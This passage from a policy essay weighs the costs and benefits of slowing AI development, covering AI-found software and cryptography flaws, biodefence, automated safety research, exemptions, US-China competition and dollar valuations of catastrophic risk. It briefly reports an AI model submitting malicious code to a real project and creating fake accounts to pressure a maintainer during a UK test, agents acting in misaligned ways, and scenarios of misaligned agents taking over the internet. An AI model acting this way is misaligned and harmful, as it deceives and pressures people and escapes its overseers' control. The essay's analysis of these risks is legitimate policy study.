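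Whether to hurry a fix depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. If the chance is 10%, and the same tenfold cost applies, a hurried fix is worth making even if it will almost certainly cause an outage. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but is much better than a collapse. The case for waiting is stronger for the large majority of flaws, which attackers never exploit.

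Hiring more reviewers would reduce both risks. Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had exposed. Volunteer projects can't do that without outside money.

Deadlines may make the problem worse, as they may have done at the FDA. From January, Anthropic aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, even if no fix exists, though maintainers can ask for two more weeks. The shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry and warns users sooner, but it could help attackers if the backlog keeps maintainers from finishing fixes in time.

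### A weakness in a future standard

AI can also find flaws in a system before anyone depends on it. HAWK, designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

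Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

The discovery was valuable largely because it came before anyone had deployed HAWK, when withdrawing it cost little. If governments and companies had already adopted it, they would have had to replace it everywhere while attackers looked for the same weakness. Finding the weakness a few months later might have done no harm, but a delay until after adoption could have been very expensive.

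Different policies would have delayed the discovery by different amounts. Frontier pacing that postponed Mythos Preview by a year would probably have postponed the discovery too, unless human experts or another model had found the weakness first. A human-pace limit might have caused a much shorter delay, since a researcher was already working with the model and cryptographers could check the result. The limit would have slowed the work more if the model had been examining hundreds of proposed standards with nobody free to direct it.

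### Why biodefence is different

Once a software fix works, a company can send it to millions of computers in a day. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue that defenders may be able to stay ahead in cybersecurity by using new models to repair flaws before attackers can use those models. They think such advance repair looks much harder in biology. AI can already design working virus genomes and does better than human virologists on questions about complicated laboratory work, while vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to make and distribute.

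The COVID-19 vaccines show that designing a vaccine faster may not make it available much sooner. Moderna's still took about eleven months after its design was final, and AI that produced the design instantly would not have shortened that time. A human-pace limit on vaccine design would therefore delay protection very little if people reviewed the design quickly. The limit could do more harm in work that AI speeds up from start to finish, such as searching health data for early signs of an outbreak.

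If faster AI helps attackers more than defenders, slowing it down gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories, so the effect on defence counts in favour of frontier pacing. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Fist and Khan's essay, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two through engineered viruses. Fist and Khan are more cautious and call the risks plausible but hard to evaluate.

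A human-pace limit might also slow some attackers in biology, because anyone who wants to turn a design into a physical organism needs materials and equipment. Requiring suppliers to have a person check AI-designed orders would slow both honest researchers and attackers who relied on those suppliers. It would not slow laboratories that already had what they needed. There is no comparable checkpoint for attacks that consist only of software.

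Waiting also holds back biodefence. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that shared human aims could counter new biological weapons and other threats, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If the danger from engineered viruses is rising anyway, a long delay leaves people exposed without that help. The argument is weaker if advanced AI would arrive before its defences are ready, since the models that could design a treatment could also design a virus.

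### Safety research at machine speed

AI safety research is also AI-assisted, so a human-pace limit would slow it too. The loss could be large because AI agents have become good at some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Fist and Khan describe an earlier project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open safety problem. The models achieved a 97% improvement on the chosen measure in about the time two human researchers took to achieve 23%.

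In both projects the agents had a score to improve. An agent can try a method, see the result and try again many times a day, so requiring a person to approve every attempt would remove most of its advantage. Requiring a person to choose the measure and examine the final method would slow the work far less. The same choice arose with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where people could check the statement of the theorem and let a computer check the steps. But a safety score is weaker evidence than a formal proof, because a model can score well on a test for deception and still deceive people in situations the test leaves out.

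AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least that high, about 55 right answers, about one time in 25. Since this was the best of several models, some of its lead over guessing may be luck.

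Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). The experts' answers aren't perfect, since people also disagree about research, but for now people judge proposals better than models do.

Given 100 pairs of proposals, the best model would pick the better proposal in about 60 pairs, and people would do so in about 77. Human judgement is therefore worth waiting for when a bad choice would waste months of work, but less so when agents can easily try both proposals. People also have to check whether the ten failures matter in larger models, whether a method that reduces one failure creates another, and whether a good score reflects a safer model or only one that is better at the test.

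Whether slowing safety research makes AI more dangerous depends on what else slows down. Suppose that, without a limit, dangerous AI would arrive in two years. Each year, AI agents do four units of safety work and people do one unit on their own. A limit halves the speed of the AI-assisted work it covers.

| Policy | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work by AI agents | Safety work by people alone | Total |
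|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Limit slows AI development and safety research | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Limit slows only safety research | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Limit slows development but exempts safety research | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The limit does harm in the third row, which could describe a country that follows the rule while rivals do not slow down. The fourth row looks much better, but that result depends on safety research not speeding up AI development, and some of it would. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety research.

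### Who gets an exemption

Exempting defensive work seems an obvious answer, and companies already run several such exemptions. Project Glasswing gave selected partners direct access to a model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards that block misuse. Customers can have their code scanned by the stronger Mythos 5 and receive the results, but most get no direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The US government has a 30-day early access programme. These exemptions cover access to models and their safeguards, so a human-pace limit would also need exemptions from its checking rules.

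Anthropic's disclosure policy has an emergency exemption that is fairly easy to apply. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt from the agreed pace, and the company aims for a fix or other protection within seven days. Outsiders can often confirm that an attack has happened, whereas anyone can claim to be doing defensive research. Exemptions that depend on an event are therefore harder to abuse, but they come too late for work such as the study of HAWK, which was useful because no attack had happened yet.

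Many defensive skills can also be used to attack. Finding a flaw, for example, is the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Mythos Preview found a weakness in a cryptography library that billions of devices rely on and built a working attack to demonstrate it. The maintainers have since fixed the weakness. Writing and testing a repair is much less useful to an attacker, so a regulator could exempt that work more freely than the search for flaws. Giving defenders scan results instead of the model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, also reduces what someone posing as a defender could gain.

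Suppose a company exempts 1,000 users from the limit and one of them is an attacker. The exemption still reduces total harm if the attacker does less than 999 times as much damage as the average defender prevents. That seems a reasonable bet for many kinds of software security. It would be reckless for virus design, where a single attacker might kill millions of people, so an exemption for biodefence would need to be narrower, with much stricter checks on its users.

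Companies now make many of these decisions themselves, although they have a commercial interest in the result. A company that chooses its own partners can favour its customers, and one that sells security tools gains when its model looks both dangerous and indispensable. A public agency would have less reason to favour anyone, but it might take months to decide on a request that defenders needed answered in a day. Fist and Khan want thresholds based on careful analysis that define which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and incentives to move people and computing power into defence. Setting thresholds in advance would leave less room for favouritism, though officials would have to revise them as models improved. Wiener (2020) recommends learning in this way, through a sequence of decisions. Exemptions could follow this approach by expiring unless the holder can show what they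 achieved.

An exemption can also create the danger that the limit was meant to prevent. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. An exemption for safety work would have covered this test. Requiring human approval for anything the model sent outside the test would have slowed only those few actions.

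## How much risk a slower pace removes

A delay makes AI less dangerous if people use the time to make it safer, and if the limit covers the work that creates the danger. The size of the reduction depends on four numbers:

risk removed = w × R × [1 − (1 − f)^D]

The starting risk, R, is the catastrophic risk if nobody slows down. The safety progress rate, f, is the fraction of the remaining risk that each year of further safety work removes. D is the delay in years, and w is the share of the risk that comes from activity the limit affects. Bostrom models the fall in risk the same way, but without w.

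Suppose the starting risk is 10%, safety progress reduces the remaining risk by 20% a year, and the limit delays AI-driven change by two years. The risk falls to 8% after one year and 6.4% after two, so the delay removes 3.6 percentage points. If half the risk comes from developers the limit doesn't cover, the delay removes 1.8 points.

This estimate includes only the time gained. A human-pace limit could also reduce risk directly, because people who have to understand each step may catch a failure before it spreads. But it could slow safety research as well. In the earlier example, a limit that slowed both development and safety research led to 12 units of safety work instead of 10. If five units cut the risk by 20%, the two extra units remove only 0.9 percentage points.

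### Estimates of the starting risk

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. For only those disasters caused by losing control of AI, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers considerably. The survey was done before AI agents could break into other organisations' computers.

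More recent estimates mostly come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and objects that such figures have no data behind them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since someone could favour slowing down while putting it at only 1%.

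Shendruk is right that nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. The estimates still matter, because anyone who allows or forbids a slowdown is acting on some view of the risk. The reduction is proportional to R, so a starting risk of 1% would cut the 3.6 points to 0.36, and a starting risk of 50% would raise them to 18. Hubinger's figure may also be lower than R, the risk without any slowdown, because he was forecasting what will happen and may already have allowed for some slowing down.

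AI could also cause catastrophes short of extinction. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, but the danger is nearer than most extinction scenarios. A limit on what agents may do without approval would address it directly.

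### How much a year buys

Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat the risk as a roll of the dice, because developers and governments can change the odds. In his November essay he writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". In September he had argued that time is worth more now than in 2023, when others first called for a pause. The 2023 models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for signs of danger to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models go wrong in ways researchers can examine.

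Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing. He and his colleagues do not think anyone is a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time they think is needed, so they conclude that the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. They read Amodei as relying on domestic measures, though they admit he doesn't say so. His plan includes coordination with China.

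Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online forum that a well-timed five-year slowdown could easily cut the risk by half or more, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. Halving the risk in five years means reducing it by about 13% each year. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would remove more than a tiny amount of risk, though he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this.

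Greenblatt also gave 0.1 percentage points as the smallest cut in risk for which he would accept a year's delay. The figure is not an estimate of how much risk a year's delay removes. If the risk starts at 10%, halving it in five years removes an average of one percentage point a year, ten times his minimum.

If "very small" means 1%, the formula shows what each side has to believe. The table starts from a risk of 10%.

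| Safety progress rate | Risk left after two years | Years needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 13% a year | 7.6% | 17 |
| 20% a year | 6.4% | 10 |
| 50% a year | 2.5% | 3.3 |
| 68% a year | 1.0% | 2 |

Amodei's extra year or two is enough only if safety work removes about two-thirds of the remaining risk each year. If the starting risk is 50%, that rate leaves about 5% after two years, so some of the disagreement may be about the starting risk. Nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces risk. Anthropic's agents reduced ten failures in small models in a single project, which suggests that some safety work can go quickly, but the hard part may be failures that nobody knows how to measure yet.

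The policies now proposed would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that the shortest waiting period Amodei proposes would delay it by about four months, because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If each year of delay removes 20% of the risk, 126 days would lower a 10% risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Amodei's other proposals might add to this.

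The rate probably also changes over time. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until developers have a system capable of AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Progress would then be very rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help them. He expects it to stay fairly fast for about another year, return to a moderate rate for several years, and then become very slow. If he is right, pausing for a few months just before deployment could remove more risk than pausing for a year now. But these stages are assumptions, and a late pause may be the hardest to arrange, since rivals would be close to the same goal. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

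People might not be able to tell whether a pause had worked. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 10% of its tests. It would take several hundred independent tests to distinguish that system reliably from one with a 6.4% chance.

### Rivals who keep going

A limit slows only the people who obey it. If American companies slow down, work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. In the worked example, the half that the limit doesn't reach carries 5 points of risk. If the limit made that half more than 36% riskier, for instance by giving the lead to a careless rival, it would do more harm than good.

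The writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). If American developers slowed down only until their Chinese rivals caught up, they would remove 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points of a 10% risk at a safety progress rate of 20%. Even at 68%, nine months would leave a risk of about 4%, which is not very small. This is the strongest argument for the AI Futures Project's view that an agreement is necessary.

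Avi Parrack thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, he accepts the safety case for pacing and asks what the United States would lose strategically. He argues that the real American advantage is computing power, with about nine times as much for AI as China has. Wang's figure is roughly seven times, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

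More computing power allows more experiments at once and more AI researchers to run them. Research doesn't divide up perfectly, so its speed increases by a smaller factor than computing power does. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the ratio. The lab could match the Chinese pace with under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much as its rival, it would move about 1.4 times as fast.

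Parrack's ratio implies that American labs could slow down much more than their lead alone would allow. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away for an American lab at full speed. A Chinese lab that is nine months behind and takes 1.9 times as long to do the same work would need a little over five years. The American lab could then take about three extra years and still finish first. At a 20% reduction in risk per year, that delay would remove 4.9 points of risk.

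He also expects pacing to slow progress less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might be as fast as rushing if it avoided such setbacks. Slowing down would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise give China much of their lead overnight.

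One of three objections Parrack raises himself is that China might pool its computing power while American companies compete. If four American companies shared their country's ninefold advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project, and the speed advantage would shrink from 1.9 to 1.5. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips. When the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China could match them.

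He also worries that export controls on chips, on which the whole argument depends, might fail. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. The United States might also accidentally slow down too much and fall behind. Keeping research spending at twice China's would leave a margin for error, but only if Washington knew how much China was spending.

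The other weakness is that ideas spread between labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that labs with little computing power can pick up methods from gossip, from new employees or by reconstructing them from public information. If Chinese labs advanced at about half the American speed without such help, the gap would grow by nearly six months every year. The American lead is still only six to nine months, which suggests that Chinese labs are getting a lot of help.

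This makes it harder for the United States to pull ahead, but slowing the leaders may also slow everyone else. *America First* argues that it would slow freely available models from the rest of the world, though it calls this speculation. If the argument is correct, an American limit would cover more of the risk than America's share of AI development suggests.

An agreement between the United States and China would extend the reach of a slowdown further. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Bostrom warns that the parties might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. He suggests a smaller deal in which both countries suspend large training runs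 for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. If talks fail, Lifland would go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire in 14 ways, several of which involve rivals or cheating. Eight others appear below, with the best available replies.

| What could go wrong | Reply |
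|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse another when it would help | Amodei agrees about 2023 but thinks current models are worth studying |
| Bad rules add paperwork without reducing risk | Evaluators working inside companies can check the safety work itself |
| Warnings go unheeded, nothing happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility | A warning of a 10% risk is compatible with nothing happening nine times in ten, though the public may not see it that way |
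| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and speeds up the race | Governments already compete over AI chips |
| The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left | Parrack's version slows research but lets companies keep deploying AI |
| The world waits longer for AI that could reduce other dangers | Exemptions for defensive work recover part of the loss |
| Campaigners become extreme and the debate polarises | Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for pacing, so support is not confined to AI's opponents |
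| AI companies unite against regulation and sideline safety researchers | Many of their employees have signed a letter supporting pacing tools, though support may fade once a rule costs money |

Bostrom also worries that if companies go on building data centres during a pause, they can use all the new capacity at once when research resumes. Suppose computing power doubles every year, research speed grows with its square root, and the world pauses research for two years when dangerous AI is two years away. When research resumes, labs have four times the computing power and work twice as fast as before the pause. They finish the remaining work in about 14 months instead of two years, so the two-year pause delays dangerous AI by only about 14 months. If each year of delay cuts the risk by 20%, the pause removes about 2.3 percentage points of risk instead of 3.6. The faster progress after the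 pause would also give the world less practice in living with weaker AI.

Slowing down without stopping avoids some of this, and a government could lift a cap on research computing in stages. A human-pace limit has a further advantage if it stays in force, because extra chips would not speed up the steps that wait for a person, so less progress would build up to be released later.

The opposite danger is that a temporary measure never ends. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill. A permanent ban would remove more of the AI risk than a two-year delay, but the cures would never come. A global government strong enough to enforce a moratorium would also greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, according to *AI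 pause will likely backfire*, and Bostrom shares that concern.

He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless one country or international body controlled the decision. A pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading company uses up its own lead, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up, but the companies' leads are only months long. A law could expire unless legislators renewed it, which would force them to justify it again. This would keep a limit from lasting through neglect, but voters could still keep renewing it out of fear.

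## What people would pay to lower the risk

In the earlier example, a two-year delay lowered a 10% catastrophic risk by 3.6 percentage points. Most costs of delay are in dollars, so comparing the two requires a dollar value for a percentage point of risk. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gets one from the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person:

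1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

American output is about $85,000 a person, so this is more than a year's income. The payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, and people could spread it out. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones estimates the payment at roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

Jones got the idea from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. To avoid infection, people cut back on economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice to reduce it could be worthwhile.

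The pandemic supports a much smaller payment than the VSL does. Giving up 4% of GDP for a 0.3% risk of death comes to 13% of a year's GDP per percentage point of risk, or about $11,000 a person, a ninth of the VSL's $100,000. But the 0.3% died despite the precautions, and nobody knows exactly how many more would have died without them. Jones doubts 4% was the right amount and does not want to dwell on the comparison. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

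### Jones's rule

What people would pay to remove a risk is not what they should spend on it, because the money may not work. Jones therefore imagines a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period a catastrophe happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the rest of life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, another dollar does equal good either way:

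u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what a dollar of consumption is worth. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x, and then dividing by u′(c) × c, gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so s / (1 − s) is that spending divided by consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption.

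Jones then puts in numbers that he considers low. He takes η as 0.01, so that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. He sets the risk at 1%. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or a little under 1.8% of GDP.

For the full model he has to say how the risk responds to money. In his baseline case a 1% risk arrives after ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

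| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
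| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline counts only people alive today. The last row adds a future generation of the same size, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0 and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on lowering the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed starting risks up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 13% of the simulations gave zero.

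Spending nothing is right when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, spending nothing is right. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or 0.3 if the starting risk were 0.1%.

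### Counting ten years of costs

These shares of GDP look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that in the baseline case, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs about $85,000 per American, but at a VSL of $10 million the reduction is worth only $25,000 to each. The spending comes to $34 million per expected death prevented.

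The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending toward lowering the risk but only one year of the consumption people give up. The American judge Richard Posner warned against a similar mistake in an article on tsunamis, *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). He says that the annual costs of protection must be compared with annual expected losses, not total ones.

If the cost is counted for all ten years, the value of life in the formula falls to a tenth, because 180 years of consumption is 18 ten-year periods. The risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so Jones's results now apply to a starting risk ten times higher. Optimal spending is then 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, the median in the AI Impacts survey, and 15.8% for a 10% risk, close to Hubinger's estimate. It is zero for a 1% risk and rises above zero at a risk of about 2.4%.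 By a rough calculation, it would be zero in more than four in five of the main simulations, up from one in three.

The lower bound also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to about 0.18%, or $55 billion. In the same slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. That would total $1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the money would be well spent if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points. We can only guess whether it would, and Jones's curve for effectiveness is also a guess. The first billions spent on a neglected problem may achieve far more than the curve implies.

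### From tiny risks to large ones

The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and a 10% risk is a thousand times larger. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, define the VSL as a "local" rate of exchange between money and risk, meaning one that holds for small changes. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* warns that multiplying the VSL by the deaths prevented gives inaccurate answers when the change in risk is large.

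In a 2020 study of Covid-19, the economist James Hammitt found that the amount people would pay per unit of risk reduction falls as the reduction grows, though only modestly at first. It falls because people run out of money.

Jones's assumptions give a rough idea of how much. In his model, someone whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much. Suppose a person gives up the same share p of consumption in each of ten years to remove a risk R of dying at the end of them. Ignoring discounting, the most they would pay satisfies

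10 × [1 / (1 − p) − 1] = R × 179

where 179 is $10 million divided by $56,000.

| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most a person would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,800 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $264,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $359,000 |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $504,000 |

Multiplying by the VSL is therefore acceptable for reductions of up to about 1 percentage point, but for 10 points it gives nearly three times the correct amount. The 3.6-point reduction from the two-year delay would be worth about $219,000 a person, not $360,000. People who could borrow, or pay over more than ten years, would pay more than the amounts in the table.

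The value of a statistical life (VSL) is uncertain even for small risks. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, point out that in many surveys the amount people say they would pay varies too little with the size of the risk reduction, possibly because the reductions are too small to mean anything to them.

If AI companies impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, it may be fairer to ask how much compensation those people would demand than how much they would pay to lower the risk. Their income doesn't limit what they could demand, and some would not accept a large risk of death for any sum.

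### Posner, Matheny and ordinary cost-benefit analysis

*The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews a 2004 book in which Posner put a dollar value on catastrophes. He worked backwards from what the world spent on a risk to the probability that would justify the spending. At the time, the world spent about $4 million a year looking for dangerous asteroids. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for people who would never be born, at $50,000 each. At that value, $4 million a year is reasonable if the annual chance of extinction is about 1 in 150 million, which is not far from astronomers' estimates for the largest asteroids. But for a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, the spending made sense only if the chance was about 1 in 800 million, and the real chance was about 1 in 250,000. He concluded that the world should spend more.

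Parson agrees with the conclusion but not with the method, because the right amount to spend depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. It is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however terrible the danger is, and small if a cheap measure would end it. Jones's formula accounts for this with η, which Posner's division leaves out. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* adds that Posner undercounted existing spending. For bioterrorism, he included $2 billion a year of research but not the intelligence and military work that disrupts terrorists.

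The $50,000 was about a hundredth of the usual value of a statistical life (VSL), and Posner applied it only to events with an annual probability below one in a million. Parson finds no good reason for the reduction. He cites work by Ronald Howard showing that the value people place on each unit of risk is roughly constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000. The usual VSL is therefore a better guide to valuing the risk from an asteroid than a 10% risk from AI.

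*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) also counted all the people who might live in the future, which makes the totals much larger. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) updated that work and estimated that if humanity could spread through the solar system, each dollar spent on detecting asteroids would save about 500 million future lives on average.

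Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can't use such numbers, because voters would not accept the sacrifices they imply. They say the interests of people alive today are enough to justify spending on prevention. Combining published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put an American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

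They estimate that a package of measures such as better vaccines, arms control and AI safety research would cost under $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death: 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
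| At $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Discounted at 7% for ten years | $646 billion |

Shulman and Thornley chose the lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) and the highest discount rate that American agencies use, and the benefits of the package still exceed its cost. They think a larger cut in risk is more likely, and with that cut, the usual VSL and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

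The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only by saying that it is a low bar. A small part of the package, at most $10 billion, is for AI, and on their figures that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 chance in 65,000. This is a strong argument for funding safety research but not for a human-pace limit. They themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures and better products, and they list slowing down even slightly risky technologies among the policies that voters would reject.

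Pricing AI risk separately from other dangers may also be a mistake. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in work summarised by the American Economic Association, show that dealing with one catastrophe changes how much it is worth paying to prevent another. For example, asteroid defence becomes less valuable once climate change is no longer a threat, even though deflecting an asteroid is no harder.

### Cheaper ways to save a life

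Critics of Jones's approach object that $10 million is a very high price for a life when good health charities can save one for a few thousand dollars. Newberry puts the price at about $3,500, so $10 million could save nearly 3,000 people. In Jones's baseline case, spending a year of American GDP would save about 20 million lives worldwide on average, at about $1.4 million each, or some 400 times the charities' price.

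For a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, this is a good reason to give to health charities first, at least while they can still use the money. At $3,500 a life, $100 billion a year would save 29 million people, about half of everyone who dies each year, but the cheap opportunities would run out long before that.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people would pay for their own safety. The United States values preventing a traffic death at $14.2 million, and few people conclude that it should remove crash barriers because the same money could save thousands of children abroad. The argument for spending the money abroad is also weaker against a human-pace limit than against a spending programme. Dropping a programme frees money that a government could give to charities, whereas dropping the limit speeds up growth, and most of the gains would go to people who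 never donate them.

### What asteroid defence shows

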